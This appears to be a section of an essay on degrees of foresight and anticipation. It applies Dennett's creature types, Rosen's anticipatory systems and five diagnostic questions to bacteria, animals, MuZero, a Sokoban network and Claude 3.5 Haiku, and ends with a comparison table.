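### Trying out an action before doing it

Unlike Rosen, Butz and colleagues think a well-made reaction only looks clever. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to sharpen this contrast by asking how different creatures get rid of bad options.

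*Darwinian creatures* have fixed responses from birth, and those with bad ones die. *Skinnerian creatures*, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different responses in the world and repeat the ones that bring a reward. A bad response can lead to a wasted trip or an injury. *Popperian creatures*, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, try out actions in an inner environment first, so a bad idea can fail without harming the creature.

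A Skinnerian creature, one that learns by reinforcement, can fail to notice that its actions don't cause its rewards. Riegler recounts how Skinner fed hungry pigeons at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. The birds began to repeat what they had happened to be doing when the food came, such as turning round or bobbing their heads. A payoff learner could do the same, because it raises its stored value for turning whenever food follows a turn, without checking whether the food would have come anyway.

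In Dennett's terms, the bacteria that prepare for maltose are Darwinian and Lind's simulated ravens are Skinnerian. MuZero is Popperian, and rats that pass a devaluation test probably are too. The slime mould fits none of these categories, because its rhythm changes within a few hours rather than being fixed from birth, no reward selects the rhythm, and the mould has no inner environment in which to test one.

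Dennett's contrast also suggests that foresight does not require a system to run its model at the moment of choice. A Dyna agent that practises overnight in simulation learns from simulated mistakes instead of making real ones. It would be odd to deny it foresight because the simulation ran a few hours before the choice.

The cognitive scientist Giovanni Pezzulo holds that a true mind, unlike a merely adaptive system, can represent what is not there, such as something it wants or something that isn't yet true. It must also produce the representation from within, not simply as an effect of what it currently perceives.

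Meeting only half of this requirement is not enough. The cyanobacterial clock runs without a present stimulus but represents only the current hour. The negative image in the electric fish concerns something that has not yet happened, but its only known trigger is the fish's own command.

The second half is also hard to apply strictly, because almost everything has a trigger. The words of the first line trigger "rabbit" in Haiku, and MuZero's search starts from the current observation. A more workable reading is that the process must be able to continue from its own output without new input, as MuZero's search does. Pezzulo's requirement then comes close to requiring a runnable model.

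### Thick fur and other objections

Dodig-Crnkovic takes a position between these views. She holds that anticipation comes in degrees, from chemical traces in single cells to the models in human brains, but that nervous systems brought a qualitative change because they can simulate what would happen under different actions. If foresight also comes in degrees, we should be able to say what increases along the scale. Several objections to counting the simplest cases as foresight help identify what that is.

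One objection to the generous definitions is that they include far too much. If every trait that suits the future because it suited the past counts as a model, then so does an Arctic animal's thick year-round fur, which makes it ready for next winter. In *Anticipation and dynamics*, Nadin (2010) likewise warns of "a real risk of trivialising anticipation" if researchers overlook how many ways there are of understanding it.

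Broad accounts of anticipation can still exclude some cases. Sims requires the organism to capture a regular sequence of events, not just any property of the world. Permanent fur does not meet this requirement because it does not change when a sign of winter appears. Dodig-Crnkovic distinguishes traces that an organism uses from passive ones, such as the dent a blow leaves in a metal plate.

In *Anticipation in the natural sciences*, Poli (2017) makes a similar point about physics, where both earlier and later conditions can appear to determine an event. For example, light passing from air into water takes the quickest route between two points, so a physicist can use its end point to work out its path. Poli argues that the light is still only reactive, because a physical system cannot use information about later conditions to change its behaviour.

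Under these replies, permanent fur does not count as implicit anticipation, but fur that thickens as the days shorten does. That is reasonable, since the animal changes before the cold arrives, as the cyanobacteria do. A street lamp that a sensor switches on at dusk, before it is fully dark, also seems to count. The replies therefore separate implicit anticipation from merely being well suited to the future, but if street lamps lack foresight, foresight must require more than implicit anticipation.

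Dodig-Crnkovic does not always follow her own standard. She says a set of chemical reactions that sustain one another "anticipates" a continued supply of ingredients. Such a set persists because of its history, but it does not respond to any sign that the supply will continue, so it seems closer to the dented plate.

It is also tempting to object that an evolved link only records the past and so predicts nothing. This proves too much, because every model gets its content from somewhere, and usually from the past. MuZero's model summarises games that it has already played. What the link from lactose to maltose lacks is a prediction that the cell keeps until the outcome is known. In the notation that Chrisley adapted from Rosen, x\*(t+1, t) is what a system predicts at time t for time t+1. A system can register that it was wrong only if it later computes something like

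error = x(t+1) − x\*(t+1, t)

*The many aspects of anticipation* explains that Rosen recognised this requirement. He distinguished *feedback* controllers, which correct a deviation after it occurs, as a thermostat does, from *feedforward* controllers, which act on the predictions of a model that runs faster than the system they control. A feedforward controller can learn from experience only if it also measures how far reality deviated from its predictions. Rosen thought it ironic that feedforward control has to rely on feedback, the simpler kind.

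Another objection is that natural selection did the predicting and the organism did not. But selection did not predict anything either, and it matters little who built a model. Sims describes four ways in which an organism could acquire one:

- through a mutation
- through inherited changes in how its genes work
- through learning that one event goes with another
- through the Baldwin effect, in which learned behaviour helps a population survive until mutations make it innate

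A system could learn a model or be given the same model by a programmer. A conventional chess program gets the rules from its programmer and never learns anything, yet it looks ahead through possible moves. Learning from experience is therefore evidence that a system's predictions are its own, but it is not required for looking ahead.

The strongest objection to Rosen's answer is that a model the organism cannot run explains nothing beyond what the correlation already explains. A biologist could say that *E. coli* contains a model in which maltose follows lactose, or more simply that lactose switches on the maltose genes because cells with this link outgrew the others. Both accounts predict the same behaviour. Mitchell's cost-benefit formula even predicted that the response would be partial, without assuming that the cell contains a model.

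Judith Rosen, the theorist's daughter, replies in her preface to the second edition of his book that an organism's mistakes reveal its model. Growers make poinsettias flower for Christmas by imitating the conditions that precede flowering in the plants' native climate. In western New York State, native plants start to go dormant in the second half of August, while tropical plants in the same gardens keep flowering until the first frost kills them.

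These examples show that the plants depend on past conditions, but a fitted reaction would produce the same mistakes. The tropical plants are an especially weak example because their ancestors never faced such winters, so they have no response to an approaching winter that could go wrong.

The objection works against the lactose link but not against every model that an organism cannot start from an imagined state. Saying that a cyanobacterium contains a model of the day, in the form of a clock, explains its daily rhythm in constant light, which a link from a cue to a response cannot. A runnable model can also explain why rats choose correctly after the food's value changes, and how a Sokoban network can extend routes across a grid much larger than any it trained on.

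### Five questions that separate the cases

These objections and replies suggest five questions that researchers can ask about any system that seems to anticipate.

1. **Can the system register that its prediction failed?** The electric fish can, because the part of the real input that the negative image did not cancel changes the next image. Judith Rosen writes that there is no way to know from within a model that the world has changed. This is true of the lactose link, but not of a system that compares its prediction with the outcome.
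2. **Can it relearn within its own life?** The answer can differ between mechanisms in the same organism. *E. coli* cannot unlearn the lactose link, but Dodig-Crnkovic points out that bacteria can store pieces of a virus's DNA in their own and use them to recognise the virus later. This changes the individual cell, and its descendants inherit the change.
3. **Can it handle a sequence that neither it nor its ancestors have met?** A runnable model has a great advantage here because it can combine familiar steps in new ways. In a predictable world with 20 states and five actions, it needs only 100 entries, one for each action in each state. Ten actions can follow one another in 5^10, or almost ten million, different orders, and the same 100 entries predict the result of every one.
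4. **Can one prediction serve a new end?** The python can't use what its muscles register about its prey to find the prey's head. A rat can use what it knows about a lever either to get a food or, after an illness, to avoid it.
5. **Can it compare alternatives?** A payoff learner compares stored numbers. MuZero compares imagined futures, so a change in what one of those futures contains can change its choice.

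| System | Registers a failed prediction | Relearns within its life | Handles new sequences | Uses a prediction for a new end | Compares alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactose link in *E. coli* | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cyanobacterial clock | Corrects the current hour | Adjusts its phase | No | No | No |
| Slime mould | No | Yes, for a new interval | No | No | No |
| Electric fish | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | No |
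| Payoff learner in the maze | Yes, for reward | Yes | No | No | By stored value |
| Rats early in training | Yes | Yes | Some evidence from detours | Yes | Yes |
| Sokoban network | Revises its plan as it plays | Only during training | Yes | Not shown | Yes, between routes |
| MuZero | Yes, during training | Only during training | Yes | Only once its reward predictions change | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing couplets | Not shown | Not shown | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |

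If foresight comes in degrees, the cases can't be ranked on a single scale from bacteria to people, because a system can have more of one ability and less of another. The electric fish corrects its predictions better than the trained Sokoban network does, but the network can solve puzzles it has never seen.

The last three questions, about new sequences, new goals and comparisons, matter most for foresight because they test whether the system can work out something that past experience or selection did not already fix. Registering errors and relearning help to show that a prediction belongs to the system itself, but the fish does both while predicting only the effect of its own pulse. A runnable model provides all three abilities through one process, because the system can start it from a new state, run it for each option and judge the results by a new standard.

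Some systems have part of this without a runnable model. In the rat's maze, the successor representation gives the right choice immediately when the food loses its value, but goes wrong when the corridors change. It seems fair to credit such a system with limited foresight. The case for implicit anticipation is much harder to make, because the answer to each of the last three questions is "no" in every example here.

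Someone who follows Rosen can accept every entry in the table and still say that *E. coli* contains a predictive model. The disagreement is then largely about words, but if the lactose link and MuZero's search both count as foresight, biologists and computer scientists will need another term for the ability to work out what an untried action would lead to.
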